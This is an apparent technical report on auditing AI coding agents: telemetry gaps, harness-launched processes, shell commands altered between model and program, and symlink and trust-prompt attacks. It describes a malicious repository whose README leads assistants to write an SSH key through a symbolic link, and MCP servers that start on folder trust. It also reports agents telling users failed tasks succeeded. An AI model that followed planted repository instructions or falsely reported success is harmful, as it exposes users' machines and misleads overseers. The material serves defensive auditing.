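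Holmwood switched on nearly every optional telemetry field, so an ordinary installation would record less. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default leaves the text of prompts, model replies and tool arguments out of its telemetry, and replaces the name of any tool from a user-configured MCP server with `mcp_tool`. By contrast, Niemi of Elastic, which makes search and security software, notes that the telemetry of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, includes full details automatically.

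Even after an administrator turns the details on, the field for tool arguments truncates any value longer than 512 characters. A second field holds the full command, but Anthropic lists it for the Bash tool and not for the PowerShell tool that Holmwood's sessions used, so a long PowerShell command may reach the log only in part. With tracing on, Claude Code can also record the output of a successful Bash call, up to 60 KB by default, but Anthropic doesn't list this feature for the PowerShell tool either.

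The telemetry also has an event for each permission decision, with a time and a source. If a user answers "Yes" at a prompt, the source is `user_temporary`. If that answer grants access for the rest of an interactive session, later calls under the same grant have the source `config`. Calls allowed by a permission rule, a command-line flag or the permission mode also have the source `config`, and the event doesn't show which of these applied. An auditor can see that the harness allowed a call, but often can't trace it to a person's decision.

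### Joining records without a shared identifier

Network traffic and agent telemetry are easy to join because both contain each tool call's identifier, which begins with `toolu_`. Windows does not track tool calls, so its process events do not contain the identifier.

Holmwood got around this by having each test run an `echo` command with a unique marker, such as `call_v1cf9d964fd0`. A script then searched all three records for the marker. If it appeared in all three, the script labelled the call "diverged" when their contents conflicted and "agree" when they didn't. If the marker was missing from the process events, the script labelled the call "not executed". It labelled a program start with no match in the other two records a "shadow" execution.

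The method works only because Holmwood wrote the prompts, since commands in ordinary sessions contain no marker. Even in these sessions, the script could link a process to a call only if the marker appeared in that process's command line. A result of "agree" doesn't require the command lines to match.

Without a marker, an analyst has to rely on the command text, the process tree and the time. Time worked well in Holmwood's control run. The telemetry event has a timestamp of 03:40:23.642 UTC and a duration of 373 milliseconds, so the call began at about 23.269 seconds past the minute. PowerShell started at 23.284 and `cmd.exe` at 23.534, both inside that window. But an agent may run several commands at once, and the harness starts its own programs meanwhile. grith attributed one session's network lookups to another because its first script matched events by time alone.

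With tracing on, Claude Code's `TRACEPARENT` variable may be a better key, because a shell's child processes normally inherit it. A monitoring program could read the variable from each new process and match it with the telemetry. It might also distinguish programs that a tool call started from those the harness started for itself, since Anthropic describes the variable only for tool shells. Holmwood did not test tracing. On Windows, the monitoring program would need a separate way to read the variable, because process events contain command lines but no environment variables. Researchers have built other ways to make this link automatically (see "Research tools that link system events to the agent's instructions").

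### The control run

In the control run, Holmwood asked Claude Code to run one command exactly as written, an `echo` that wrote the marker to a file. The marker appeared in all three records, the telemetry recorded success, and the file had the expected contents.

Even so, when the model called the PowerShell tool, the harness placed the model's command inside a longer PowerShell script, which Windows then ran. This script sets the text encoding, runs the command, keeps its exit code and writes the shell's current directory to a temporary file. Neither the network traffic nor the telemetry shows the added code or the temporary file.

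Holmwood considers this the most important result of the experiment. The telemetry event is called `tool_result`, but it contains the command the model requested, without the code the harness adds before running it. The added code is harmless and much the same each time, so an analyst can learn to ignore it. The harness also starts PowerShell with `-NoProfile`, which skips the user's profile scripts, whereas the login shells that Codex started in grith's tests ran them.

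The process events are also incomplete. PowerShell handled the redirection to the file and passed only the `echo` part to `cmd.exe`, so the `cmd.exe` event doesn't show that the command wrote a file. The file's name appears only in the much longer command line of PowerShell, the parent process.

### A variable that two records leave unresolved

Holmwood next replaced part of the text with `$env:COMPUTERNAME`, a variable that holds the computer's name. The network traffic and the telemetry contain the variable, but the process event contains `AGENT-TEST-TH`, the test machine's name, because PowerShell filled in the value before it started `cmd.exe`.

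A computer's name is rarely sensitive, but a command can also get the path of a file to delete or the address of a server from a variable. Neither of the first two records would then identify the target.

The telemetry lacks the value because the harness copies the model's text into the event and has no access to the line that PowerShell built from it. Holmwood argues that no improvement to the telemetry could recover the value, because the harness reports the command before PowerShell makes the substitution, but Claude Code emits `tool_result` after the command finishes. The value would have appeared in the network traffic if the command had printed it, but in this test the output went to a file.

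The process events contained the value only because `cmd.exe` is a separate program. PowerShell runs many of its own commands, such as `Remove-Item`, inside its existing process. If the model had used one of those, the only process event would have been the start of PowerShell, whose command line contains the variable's name, not its value. Process events therefore don't always show what a command did, even though Holmwood presents endpoint records as the only one of the three sources to show what happened.

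### An MCP tool that did nothing

Holmwood also wrote an MCP server to produce a log entry with no action behind it. Its only tool, `audit_workspace`, does nothing and reports success. The model called the tool with an `echo` command as the argument. The network traffic and telemetry showed a successful call, but no process event contained the marker, and the file the command would have created did not exist.

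The telemetry correctly records that the server answered without an error, but a reader could mistake the entry for proof that an audit had taken place. A reader could just as easily miss extra activity, because a server that did far more than its tool's name suggests could leave the same entry. Starting with version 2.1.283, which is newer than the versions Holmwood tested, Claude Code's traces can include an MCP tool's reply. That adds little here, because the server writes the reply.

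Process events alone can't fill this gap either. A local MCP server can write a file or send data without starting another program, and would then produce no event with the marker. If the server runs on another machine, its actions leave no process events on the developer's computer. Holmwood had written the server and checked for the file, and so could be sure that nothing had happened.

### 27 program starts with no entry

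In another test, Holmwood asked Claude Code to write a sentence to a file. The sentence contained a semicolon followed by "calc is my favourite tool". The model put the sentence into a PowerShell command without quotation marks. PowerShell treated the text after the semicolon as a new command and opened the Windows calculator.

Holmwood reported this to the vendor, which closed the report as informational and replied that it expects the PowerShell tool to follow PowerShell's rules. That is reasonable as a description of the shell, since Bash would also split an unquoted line at a semicolon. But the user still has to rely on the model to add the quotation marks, and in Holmwood's attempts the model did so only some of the time.

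In the same run, Holmwood found 27 program starts that had no matching entry in the network traffic or the telemetry. The calculator was one of them. The harness had started the other 26 for its own purposes:

- numerous git commands
- a `tasklist` command, which lists running processes, to look for other editors and agents
- `reg query` commands, which read the Windows registry
- PowerShell processes with the option `-EncodedCommand`, which takes a script as Base64 text that an analyst must decode before reading

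The calculator doesn't quite belong in this group. The command that started it appears in both the network traffic and the telemetry, and a reader who knows PowerShell could have predicted the effect. The script failed to link the calculator to that command because the marker came before the semicolon and never reached the calculator's command line. Neither record contains an entry for the other 26.

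The tool call started three programs: PowerShell, `cmd.exe` and the calculator. If each of the 26 entries stands for one program, the harness started nearly nine tenths of the programs in this session without a request from the model. The share would probably be much lower in a long session with many commands, because a harness starts some of these programs when it launches.

#### What the programs were probably for

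The registry queries may have been routine checks for managed settings. Organisations can store these settings for Claude Code in the registry, under `HKLM\SOFTWARE\Policies\ClaudeCode`, so the harness has to check whether any exist. This is a guess, because Holmwood does not say which keys the commands read. The git commands probably collected information about the project.

The Windows `tasklist` command supports the idea that Claude Code lists processes to recognise editors, which could also explain the scan of environ files on Linux. It doesn't prove this, because the two systems use different commands and `tasklist` does not display environment variables.

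Codex may do something similar. In *Codex for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes PowerShell windows that kept opening to run commands that list processes and their resource use. The user traced one window to `codex.exe`. This single complaint about a fault in the desktop app is much weaker evidence than Holmwood's capture, but it suggests that Claude Code is not the only harness that lists processes.

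#### Why the clean virtual machine matters

On a developer's own computer, it is hard to tell the harness's behaviour from the effects of the user's settings. grith's machine had Gmail and Calendar servers and plugin catalogues, which accounted for some of the activity grith found. Holmwood used a clean virtual machine with no user-added MCP servers, hooks or plugins, and used the process tree to confirm that the 26 programs descended from Claude Code and were not unrelated Windows activity. These 26 programs are therefore good evidence of what the harness does by itself, at least in these versions and with telemetry and a proxy switched on.

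A working developer's machine would probably produce more, because local MCP servers and many hooks start programs of their own. The telemetry covers some of that activity, with events for MCP server connections, the start and end of hooks, and the plugins that load with a session. But Anthropic's documentation describes no event for a program that the harness starts for its own use. An administrator who relied on the telemetry could learn that a user's hook had run, but not that Claude Code had listed the machine's processes.

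#### File reads remain uncounted

Holmwood recorded only process events. The 26 programs and the harness must also have opened files, but the count doesn't include those operations, so Holmwood's figures can't be compared with grith's 2,779 files. Windows can log file activity too, but this produces far more events, and the log identifies files by internal references unless the investigator also turns on name resolution.

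The choice also affects how well the records match. When the model asks to read `README.md`, Holmwood's example of a tool call, the harness can open the file without starting another program. The call would then appear in the network traffic and the telemetry but not in the process events, which also showed nothing for the MCP tool that took no action. An organisation that checked its telemetry only against process events could mistake ordinary file reads for calls that never ran.

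### Fields missing from agent logs

Holmwood concludes that endpoint telemetry isn't enough on its own because it doesn't contain the user's request. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, find that the logs agents produce also have gaps. They report that when researchers replayed existing agent sessions through a rule checker, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

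That result comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which studied three public collections of test sessions and found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 sessions from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. But AgentDojo sessions could not contain an approval, because the agent gets a single message and cannot ask the user anything. In τ-bench, where the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes anything, the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 sessions.

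Claude Code's telemetry has a time on every event and an event for each permission decision, so the claim about approvals and timestamps does not hold for it. Other gaps do apply. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including an identifier for the approval behind an action and the state of the affected object before and after. Claude Code's `config` label is no substitute for that identifier, and the documented fields of its tool events do not include either state.

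Shah and Kathrotia examined several tracing formats, including OpenTelemetry's standard format for AI systems. These formats record times, components and tool-call identifiers, but not how far the agent should trust each piece of content, how many times it has used an approval, or which of the user's constraints disappeared when the harness condensed a long conversation. Claude Code's telemetry logs an event when it condenses a conversation, but the event includes only the approximate size before and after, so an auditor cannot see whether an instruction such as "don't touch the production database" survived.

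Shah and Kathrotia tested their own, fuller log format on 240 simulated sessions, half of which contained deliberate faults. It revealed 98.3% of the faults, compared with 23.3% for the OpenTelemetry format and 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. They chose faults that occur where their format records extra information, so the ranking was almost certain in advance. The percentages do not predict how well any of the formats would work in real sessions.

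The fuller format would probably not have recorded the 26 programs in Holmwood's capture. It tracks content as it moves between the model's context, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside environment, but has no field for the processes involved. Shah and Kathrotia list actions through unlogged channels as an unsolved problem. They also assume that an attacker cannot modify the harness, but Holmwood showed that someone who controls the machine can falsify the logs a program writes about itself.

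## Shell commands that change before they run

In Holmwood's control run, Claude Code wrapped extra PowerShell code around the model's command without changing its meaning. On some routes from the harness to the program, the meaning changes too, and the transcript then lists a command that never ran in that form. An auditor is less likely to notice this than a missing entry, because the entry looks complete.

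Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured such changes in developers' everyday sessions. They use the term "intent-execution correspondence" to mean that the program executes the action the emitted call denotes. The "intent" is the text the model wrote, interpreted by the rules of the shell named in the tool description, not what the user or the model wanted to achieve. By this standard, the command with the unquoted semicolon that opened the Windows calculator in Holmwood's test ran as intended, since PowerShell followed its own rules. So did the command whose variable PowerShell filled in later (see "Three records of the same session").

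### Five hops from the model to the program

A command passes through five handovers, or hops, and at each one the receiving side parses what it gets.

| Hop | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool serialization | The harness encodes the call's arguments, often as JSON, and the tool decodes them |
| 2. Host wrapper | The harness builds a command line around the command and starts a shell with it |
| 3. Shell parse | The shell splits the text into programs, arguments and operators |
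| 4. Process interface | The arguments pass from the shell to the program through the operating system |
| 5. Target parser | The program interprets its arguments |

Let *a* be the intended action, Π the sequence of hops, and *rᵢ* the action that the receiver at hop *i* parses. An action here includes the program, its arguments in order, operators such as pipes, the working directory, relevant environment variables and any input. The call corresponds if *rᵢ* = *a* at every hop. Otherwise, the formula for the first divergence (FD) gives the earliest hop at which they differ:

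FD(*a*, Π) = min { *i* | *rᵢ* ≠ *a* }

Suppose the model runs `node -e 'console.log("test")'` in Windows PowerShell 5.1 to print the word "test". If the harness delivers the command intact and PowerShell parses it correctly, hops 1 to 3 match the intended action. The first divergence is at hop 4, where the inner quotation marks get lost on the way to Node.js and `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. Node.js then looks for a variable called `test` and, if there is none, stops with an error that refers to the altered code.

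A fault at one hop can hide a fault at a later hop. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, one PowerShell route changed commands at both hop 2 and hop 4, which caused 69 failures. Repairing only hop 2 fixed 31 of them, repairing only hop 4 fixed none, and the other 38 needed both repairs.

### Four kinds of change, mostly on Windows

The lost quotation marks are an example of what Yang and colleagues call quote consumption, in which a second round of parsing removes quotes that belonged to the content. In re-expansion, the receiving program substitutes something else for text that was meant literally. A Windows batch file may replace `%PATH%` with the machine's list of program folders, and an interactive Bash treats `!x` as a reference to an earlier command. An arity change alters the number of arguments, for example when an empty argument disappears or a value containing a space becomes two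 values.

Two Windows shells can truncate a command. `cmd.exe`, the older Windows shell, stops at the first line break. Git Bash, the version of Bash that comes with Git for Windows, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 UTF-16 code units, or about that many characters of English text. It also merges each pair of backslashes in the argument into one, which was the most common change in the Bash sessions.

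In *Merge branch 'fix-msys2-quoting-bugs'*, a note on changes to Git, Schindelin explains why one group of such bugs occurs only on Windows. On Linux and macOS, a program that starts another can pass it a list of separate arguments. On Windows, it has to build a single command line, which the new program may split up by different rules. Schindelin's note *mingw* (2019) adds that Git needs two quoting routines on Windows because MSYS2, the runtime beneath Git Bash, removes quotes differently from the rest of the system.

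PowerShell has the same problem. Microsoft's *about_Parsing* says PowerShell joins the arguments for an outside program into one string, separated by spaces. Since version 7.3, it has preserved embedded quotation marks and empty arguments, but Yang and colleagues' developers used version 5.1, which does not. On Windows, even the newer versions keep the old behaviour by default for `cmd.exe` and batch files. The problem also affects people who aren't using an agent. *quoting-issues-with-powershell.md*, a help page for Microsoft's Azure command-line tool, warns that JSON loses its double quotes when PowerShell passes it to an outside program.

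### Recording a command without running it

Yang and colleagues could not rerun old commands to see what happened, because some might delete files or send data. Instead, they used "witnesses", which start a command the same way the harness does but replace the receiving program with one that only reports what it received.

For Bash, the witness uses `BASH_ENV`, an environment variable that names a file for Bash to run before the command. The witness's file reports the command string that Bash received, and the command never executes. For PowerShell, the witness determines which script would run by applying `powershell.exe`'s command-line rules. To inspect hop 4, it replaces the target program with a probe that records the arguments it receives.

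The next step is to decide whether a change in the text changes its meaning. In Bash, `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` are different strings, but both denote an `a`, one backslash and a `b`. Yang and colleagues therefore parse both texts with the receiver's own parser and compare the results, such as the words and operators of a Bash command or the list of arguments a program gets. Two people labelled a sample of 115 pairs of sent and received texts by hand, and this method agreed with every label. A plain string comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs in which both texts had the same effect.

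Process events like Holmwood's would be a poor substitute for a witness because they contain the command line as the calling program built it. In the Node.js example, the quotation marks disappear later, when Node.js splits that line into arguments, so the event would probably still contain `console.log("test")`. Git Bash also appears to cut long arguments after its process has started. If so, the event would contain the whole command although Bash received only part of it.

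### Changed calls on Windows

Bug reports give little idea of how common these changes are. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and placed 25% of them in the command-execution stage. But that stage also includes sandboxes, language runtimes and build systems, and users are unlikely to report a change that produces no error.

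Yang and colleagues collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows. The calls came from 261 sessions by six developers at one company over 11 weeks. The study's main figures cover 11,982 "exposed" calls, whose text contains something the known faults could affect. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a heredoc (a block of multi-line text inside a command), a pair of backslashes, or at least 1,000 characters.

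When the researchers replayed the calls through the witnesses, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 7,491 exposed calls, or 12.0%. No other Bash call changed, so the rate for all 32,259 Bash calls is about 2.8%. The researchers' repair, installed for the last three weeks, rerouted 227 of the 902, and one more stopped at an approval prompt. The remaining 674 ran in altered form, 663 with merged backslashes and 11 with their ends cut off.

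All 11 truncated commands failed with an error. Of the 663 commands with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) returned neither an error flag nor a message about parsing or quoting. Suppose an agent uses a heredoc to write a Python file containing `"\\n"`, which stands for a backslash followed by the letter n. If the two backslashes merge, the file contains `"\n"`, which stands for a line break. Bash writes the file and reports no error, and the transcript still has the original text. Yang and colleagues established that the 535 commands had changed in meaning but not how much damage they did, which may range from a broken program to one altered line of printed output.

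The silent share would be lower if the replay had reproduced every truncation. It used the shortest wrapper that Claude Code generates, but many real sessions had longer ones, which leave less room for the command. Yang and colleagues found another 231 calls that failed with parse errors only because of the longer wrapper. Adding these to the 674 lowers the silent share to about 59% of the altered Bash commands that ran.

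The 12.0% rate does not generalize well to other users. Two outside developers contributed Windows sessions as a check, and 7 of their 657 exposed calls (about 1.1%) changed, all silently. The faults therefore exist outside the original company, but their frequency depends heavily on what people ask their agents to do. Among the six developers, 23 of the 27 long sessions (at least 100 Bash calls) contained at least one changed call.

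Changes were less common in PowerShell, where they affected 297 of 4,491 exposed calls (6.6%). In 196 of these, a value lost a double quote, and in 127, the program received the wrong number of arguments. These figures cover only programs called with constant arguments, so they exclude commands that take their target from a variable, as in Holmwood's test.

### Linux depends on the harness

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex did not change any commands. Commands passed to the shell as a single argument arrived as written in all 1,779 calls from four harnesses, all 4,012 calls by nine developers and all 161,214 calls from the outside developers' Codex sessions. The table shows the changes that Yang and colleagues found in ten harnesses using different kinds of test material.

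| Harness | Changed on Windows | Changed on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 902 of 7,491 exposed Bash calls; 125 of 2,407 exposed PowerShell calls | None |
| Codex | 172 of 2,084 exposed PowerShell calls | None |
| OpenCode | 12 of 99 | None |
| Qwen Code | 30 of 31 multi-line commands | None |
| Gemini CLI | 2 of 20 test arguments | None |
| DeepSeek Harness | 2 of 20 test arguments | None |
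| Aider | 4 of 20 test arguments | 72 commands |
| OpenHands | Not applicable | 34 commands |
| SWE-ReX | Not applicable | 13 commands |
| Terminus-2 | Not applicable | 186 of 245 keystroke batches |

The four harnesses with changes on Linux either alter the command before Bash parses it or send it to a different shell. OpenHands escapes special characters. SWE-ReX splits a command and rejoins the parts with semicolons. Aider asks the model for Bash but passes the text to `/bin/sh`, which on some systems is a simpler shell called dash. Yang and colleagues got the counts for these three by passing collections of commands through the harnesses' code without a model, so the counts don't show how often commands change in ordinary use.

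Terminus-2 types its commands into an interactive Bash shell, as a person would. A tab character then triggers completion, and an exclamation mark inside double quotes can make Bash substitute an earlier command. The table covers the 245 batches that contained one of these hazards, from 4,434 public test runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness. Of these batches, 186 changed, in 137 of the 4,356 scored runs (about 3%).

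Some MCP servers also change the arguments they receive. Yang and colleagues sent 20 difficult values to each of 22 servers, and 10 servers changed at least one. On Windows, a file-system server that received the file name `a:b` wrote the data to a second stream of the file `a`, and an ordinary directory listing does not show that stream. The server reported success, and so did the others for every value they changed.

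### Errors blamed on the model

A changed command that fails can mislead the agent about the cause, because the error message seems to be about the text the model wrote. Yang and colleagues examined 426 failed calls from the Windows sessions, all with a Bash or Python parse error. They parsed the model's text without running it and attributed the failure to the model if the text was invalid. If the text was valid, they sent it through the witness to see whether it arrived unchanged. By this test, the route had caused 306 of the failures and the model 84. The other 36 arose in another interpreter that the command had started.

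They also tested whether the transcript alone is enough to find the cause. Who&When, a published method, has a language model read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. The version that reads the whole log at once attributed 97 of 102 failures to the model, although the reference labels, based mainly on two annotators' judgments, attribute 56 of them to the route. Two other versions correctly identified 29 and 25 of the 56, but each also wrongly attributed 20 other failures to the route. The witness-based method identified 54, with one false attribution.

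The 95.1% therefore comes from one judging method applied to a sample of failures with visible errors. The method used Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. A current model might do better, but it would still have to guess, because the transcript does not contain the text that the shell received. The researchers sampled each type of failure separately, so 56 out of 102 is not an estimate of how often the route is at fault. For parse errors in these sessions, 306 out of 426 (72%) is closer to such an estimate.

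Retrying solved the problem in 162 of the 306 cases. In another 30, the agent retried but gave up, and in the remaining 114 it did not retry. Each call that eventually succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a single clean request.

When a command changes before it runs, the agent can report success falsely. Yang and colleagues had 13 models each make a git commit whose message contained quotation marks, using a PowerShell route the researchers knew to be faulty. All the models wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs produced a commit with the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent told the user that the failed task had succeeded. A reviewer reading those 19 transcripts would have seen a correct command followed by a claim of success.

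### QuoteBench and one added parser

The closest earlier study, *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested a single hop. It gave models 56 tasks that each required one Bash command, such as writing a file with exact contents. It ran each reply directly, then again inside `bash -c "..."` without escaping it. The outer Bash parses the reply once more, so a double quote in it can end the string early. Because the reply was the same both times, any difference must have come from the extra parsing.

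Success fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points in all eight model configurations. Even on the 14 tasks with harmless contents, it fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing executions returned exit code zero, the usual sign of success, so an agent or log that relied on exit codes would have missed them. This supports Yang and colleagues' finding that many changes are silent.

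In another test, Li and colleagues added one sentence telling the models about the wrapper. Six of the eight configurations adapted their commands and regained 30.4 to 60.7 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 94.6% with direct execution, 30.4% when the same replies went through the wrapper's extra parser, and 91.1% when it wrote new replies for the wrapper. Comparing only the first and last scores would miss the harm the wrapper does to commands that weren't written for it. The adapted commands were also less portable, and GPT-5.6-sol's scored 55.4% when run without the wrapper.

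Li and colleagues built the faulty wrapper on purpose, so their figures don't measure how often real harnesses contain one. But when they replaced it with a real `ssh` connection, which agents may use to run commands on another machine, the losses were identical for seven configurations and within one task for the eighth. Escaping the reply properly, or saving it as a temporary script and running that, eliminated the loss.

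Yang and colleagues tested whether the temporary script could detect faults across several hops. It revealed all 20 failures caused by the wrapper alone but none of the 48 caused by the process interface, because a script run by PowerShell still has to pass arguments to other programs. For a route with faults at both hops, it revealed 31 of 69 failures.

### Repairing the hop or refusing the call

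INTACT, Yang and colleagues' own repair, works differently depending on which hop changes the command. For Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows, it saves the command to a file and has Bash load that file, so the text never passes through the faulty command line. For programs that PowerShell starts, it rewrites each constant argument so that the program's parser restores the original. For example, `print("hi")` becomes `print(\"hi\")`. If the wrapper is also faulty, INTACT then encodes the whole script in Base64 and passes it with PowerShell's `-EncodedCommand` option. For harnesses that type into Bash, it turns off completion and history expansion before the harness types the command.

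If none of these methods can deliver a call unchanged, INTACT refuses it and reports to the agent what did not run and why. For example, it refuses multi-line commands for `cmd.exe` and commands with Windows line endings for Git Bash. It also refused all 13 calls in which the researchers had deliberately introduced a fault in the target program's parser. Refusals should be rare for the tools in the main study, since INTACT refused none of the 47,119 recorded production calls on which the researchers tested it.

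The reported recovery rate of 79.2% comes from a benchmark with pairs of nearly identical tasks. Only one task in each pair contains text known to trigger a change. In 173 cases, the agent had succeeded only on the version without that text, and a command had changed in the other. Yang and colleagues replayed the agent's recorded actions with the faulty hop repaired, and 137 of the 173 then succeeded. As a control, they did the same for 187 failures in which no command had changed, and none succeeded. Of the 36 cases that still failed, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed, and in 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error. The benchmark uses the kinds of change that INTACT was built to repair, so the rate may be lower for faults that nobody has identified yet.

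In the production sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 Bash calls, including the 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added a median delay of 4 milliseconds per call. Of the 3,540 calls that ran, none arrived altered. The team has an interest in these results because it also supplies INTACT for a company's commercial desktop agent, but it has released the Claude Code version for others to test.

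The Claude Code version of INTACT replaces a long command with an instruction to load a file, and keeps the command's first line as a comment in the transcript. An auditor who wants to check the rest later may need the file, so an organisation that uses INTACT should check whether these files survive the session. Permission rules still apply to the original command, so a file name isn't approved in place of its contents. File links can cause a similar mismatch between name and contents even when the command arrives unchanged (see "Approval prompts that do not show the effect").

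## Approval prompts that do not show the effect

Even when a command or edit is carried out exactly as written, it can change a file whose name the user never saw. This can happen through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that contains only the path of another file. When a program opens the link, the kernel opens the other file instead. Developers routinely use links, for example to share one package between projects. Git stores them, so cloning a project also copies its links.

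A harness typically builds its approval prompt from the path in the tool call. If that path is a link inside the project, the prompt shows the link's name, but the edit changes the file it points to, which may be anywhere the user has permission to write. If that file is outside the project, a harness that checks only the text of the path will also wrongly classify the edit as inside it.

### Six assistants and one misleading file name

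The security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* on 8 July 2026 that it had tested six coding assistants with a malicious repository of this kind. The repository contained a README with instructions for the assistant to add a line to `project_settings.json`, which was a link to a file outside the project. In one version, that file was the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine over SSH. All six assistants followed links out of the project. The Hacker News reported no sign that attackers had used the technique.

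Afterwards, the developer would find little evidence of the write in the usual places. `git status` covers only files in the project. A system-call trace like grith's might not show the real target either, because strace prints the path that the program passed to `openat`, which may be the link's name. strace's `-y` option adds the path of the file that the kernel opened.

| Assistant | What the user saw | State on 8 July 2026 |
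|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Anthropic rejected the report; versions from 2.1.173 warn about links |
| Cursor | A proposed change with the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the write | Vendor acknowledged the report; no fix |
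| Augment | No prompt and no "Undo" button | Vendor acknowledged the report; no fix |

Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity waited for approval before writing to the file, but their prompts did not show its real path, so even a careful user would have had no reason to refuse. Showing the real path would have solved the problem for these three agents. It would not have been enough for Amazon Q and Windsurf, which wrote to the file before asking. Clicking "Reject" might restore the file, but by then an attacker could have logged in with the newly added key.

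Augment didn't ask for approval. It also followed a link to a file of fake AWS credentials outside the project and told the user in the chat that it had found a key. That message makes clear that the file's contents reached the model, which grith's counts of opened files could not show.

Wiz recommends that harnesses resolve links before displaying a prompt, warn about any target outside the project, and never write before the user approves. The harness must also write to the same file it showed the user, since the link could change between the prompt and the write. AWS said only that it had remediated the issue, so it is unclear whether Amazon Q now waits for approval. Wiz lists Augment and Windsurf as "In Progress", although both vendors had only acknowledged the report.

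A kernel-enforced sandbox would offer some protection whatever the approval prompt showed. The kernel applies its limits to the file that a symbolic link points to, so a process confined to the project directory could not use a link to write outside it.

### The target in Claude Code's reasoning

According to Wiz, Claude Code recognized in its reasoning that `project_settings.json` was "actually a zsh configuration file", a settings file for the user's shell. In the approval prompt, it then asked only whether to make the edit to `project_settings.json`, so the user, Wiz says, did not know what the agent knew about the file.

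Wiz attributes the same sentence about the zsh file to Augment, so it may have misattributed the quotation in one place. But it also quotes reasoning in which Claude Code recognised a link to "the Claude settings file", and says that Amazon Q identified the link in its reasoning too. So the observation is probably right even if one quotation is misattributed.

This does not mean that Claude Code concealed anything. The model writes the reasoning, but the harness's code presumably fills in the approval prompt from the tool call without using that reasoning, so the two can differ. A user who read the reasoning in Wiz's test could have learned the real target. The harness is still the better place for a fix, because its code can resolve every link, while a model may notice one only if it inspects the file.

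### Whether the user consented

Anthropic told Wiz in February that the scenario was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it expects the product to withstand. The user had confirmed that they trusted the directory and then approved the edit. Wiz replies that approval means little if the prompt names the wrong file.

In July, Anthropic added that the edit prompt had included a link warning since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's table, which lists 2.1.42 as the affected version. Either the early warning did not cover Wiz's case, or Wiz took its screenshots with an older version than it lists.

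Anthropic's first argument, that the user trusted the directory, is weak. In the trust prompt, the user agrees that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but the list of SSH keys is in the user's home directory, outside the directory they trusted. In Manual mode, Claude Code also asks for approval of each edit in a trusted directory, so trust alone evidently does not authorise the edit. It also needs the second approval, which the user gave for a different file.

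A better argument for Anthropic's boundary is that someone who trusts a malicious repository will probably run its tests or build scripts, which can do anything the user can do. No prompt could list all the effects of that code, so an accurate file name prevents only one of many possible attacks. But some users approve edits and refuse commands, perhaps because they are reviewing unfamiliar code, and an accurate file name in the prompt does protect them.

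Wiz also argues that "the majority of vendors" treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it. At publication, only three of the six had done so. One of the three was Google, which owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine* points out. The argument about consent doesn't depend on how many vendors agreed. In practice, though, showing an accurate path helps only users who still read the prompts.

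Claude Code's link warning may not appear when the agent copies a file with a shell command, because Anthropic describes the warning as part of the prompt for the Edit and Write tools, and shell commands have a different prompt. In May, the security company Adversa AI published SymJack, a related attack that uses a disguised file copy against six agents, including Claude Code.

### Programs that start when the user trusts a folder

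Before SymJack, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (7 May 2026) described how a project can start programs as soon as the user accepts the trust prompt. A repository can contain both MCP server definitions and settings that approve them, so the repository's author decides what starts. In grith's recording of an ordinary edit, by contrast, the user had configured the Gmail and Calendar servers.

Adversa AI examined Claude Code 2.1.129 in detail and found the same behaviour in Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. The server runs as an ordinary process with the user's privileges, outside any sandbox. It starts before the model has made a tool call, so the transcript contains no call that a reader could trace it to. Adversa AI warns that clean Claude logs do not prove that nothing ran.

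Of the four prompts, Gemini CLI's lists the MCP servers by name, Cursor CLI's gives a general warning about MCP, and Claude Code's and Copilot CLI's do not mention MCP. All four preselect the answer that trusts the folder. Gemini CLI's list has limited value because the repository's author chooses the names and can call a malicious server "linter".

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt included an option to trust a project folder with MCP switched off, and a warning that the project's MCP configuration could execute code. The newer prompt has neither.

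#### Consent to a configuration nobody has displayed

Anthropic declined this report too. It treats accepting the trust prompt as consent to the project's entire configuration, including its MCP servers. In October 2025, it had fixed a flaw that let servers start before the user answered the prompt, because the user had not yet consented. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may treat the prompt as the point of consent, but argues that users can't give informed consent without knowing what will start.

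It is useful for a project to carry its own settings because everyone who clones the repository then gets the same configuration, as Check Point Research's *RCE and API token exfiltration through Claude Code project files* explains. Claude Code's approval prompt mentions execution, but a user could reasonably read "execute files here" as a description of what Claude will do later, on request. The prompt does not suggest that a program will start immediately, and that program need not be a file in the folder.

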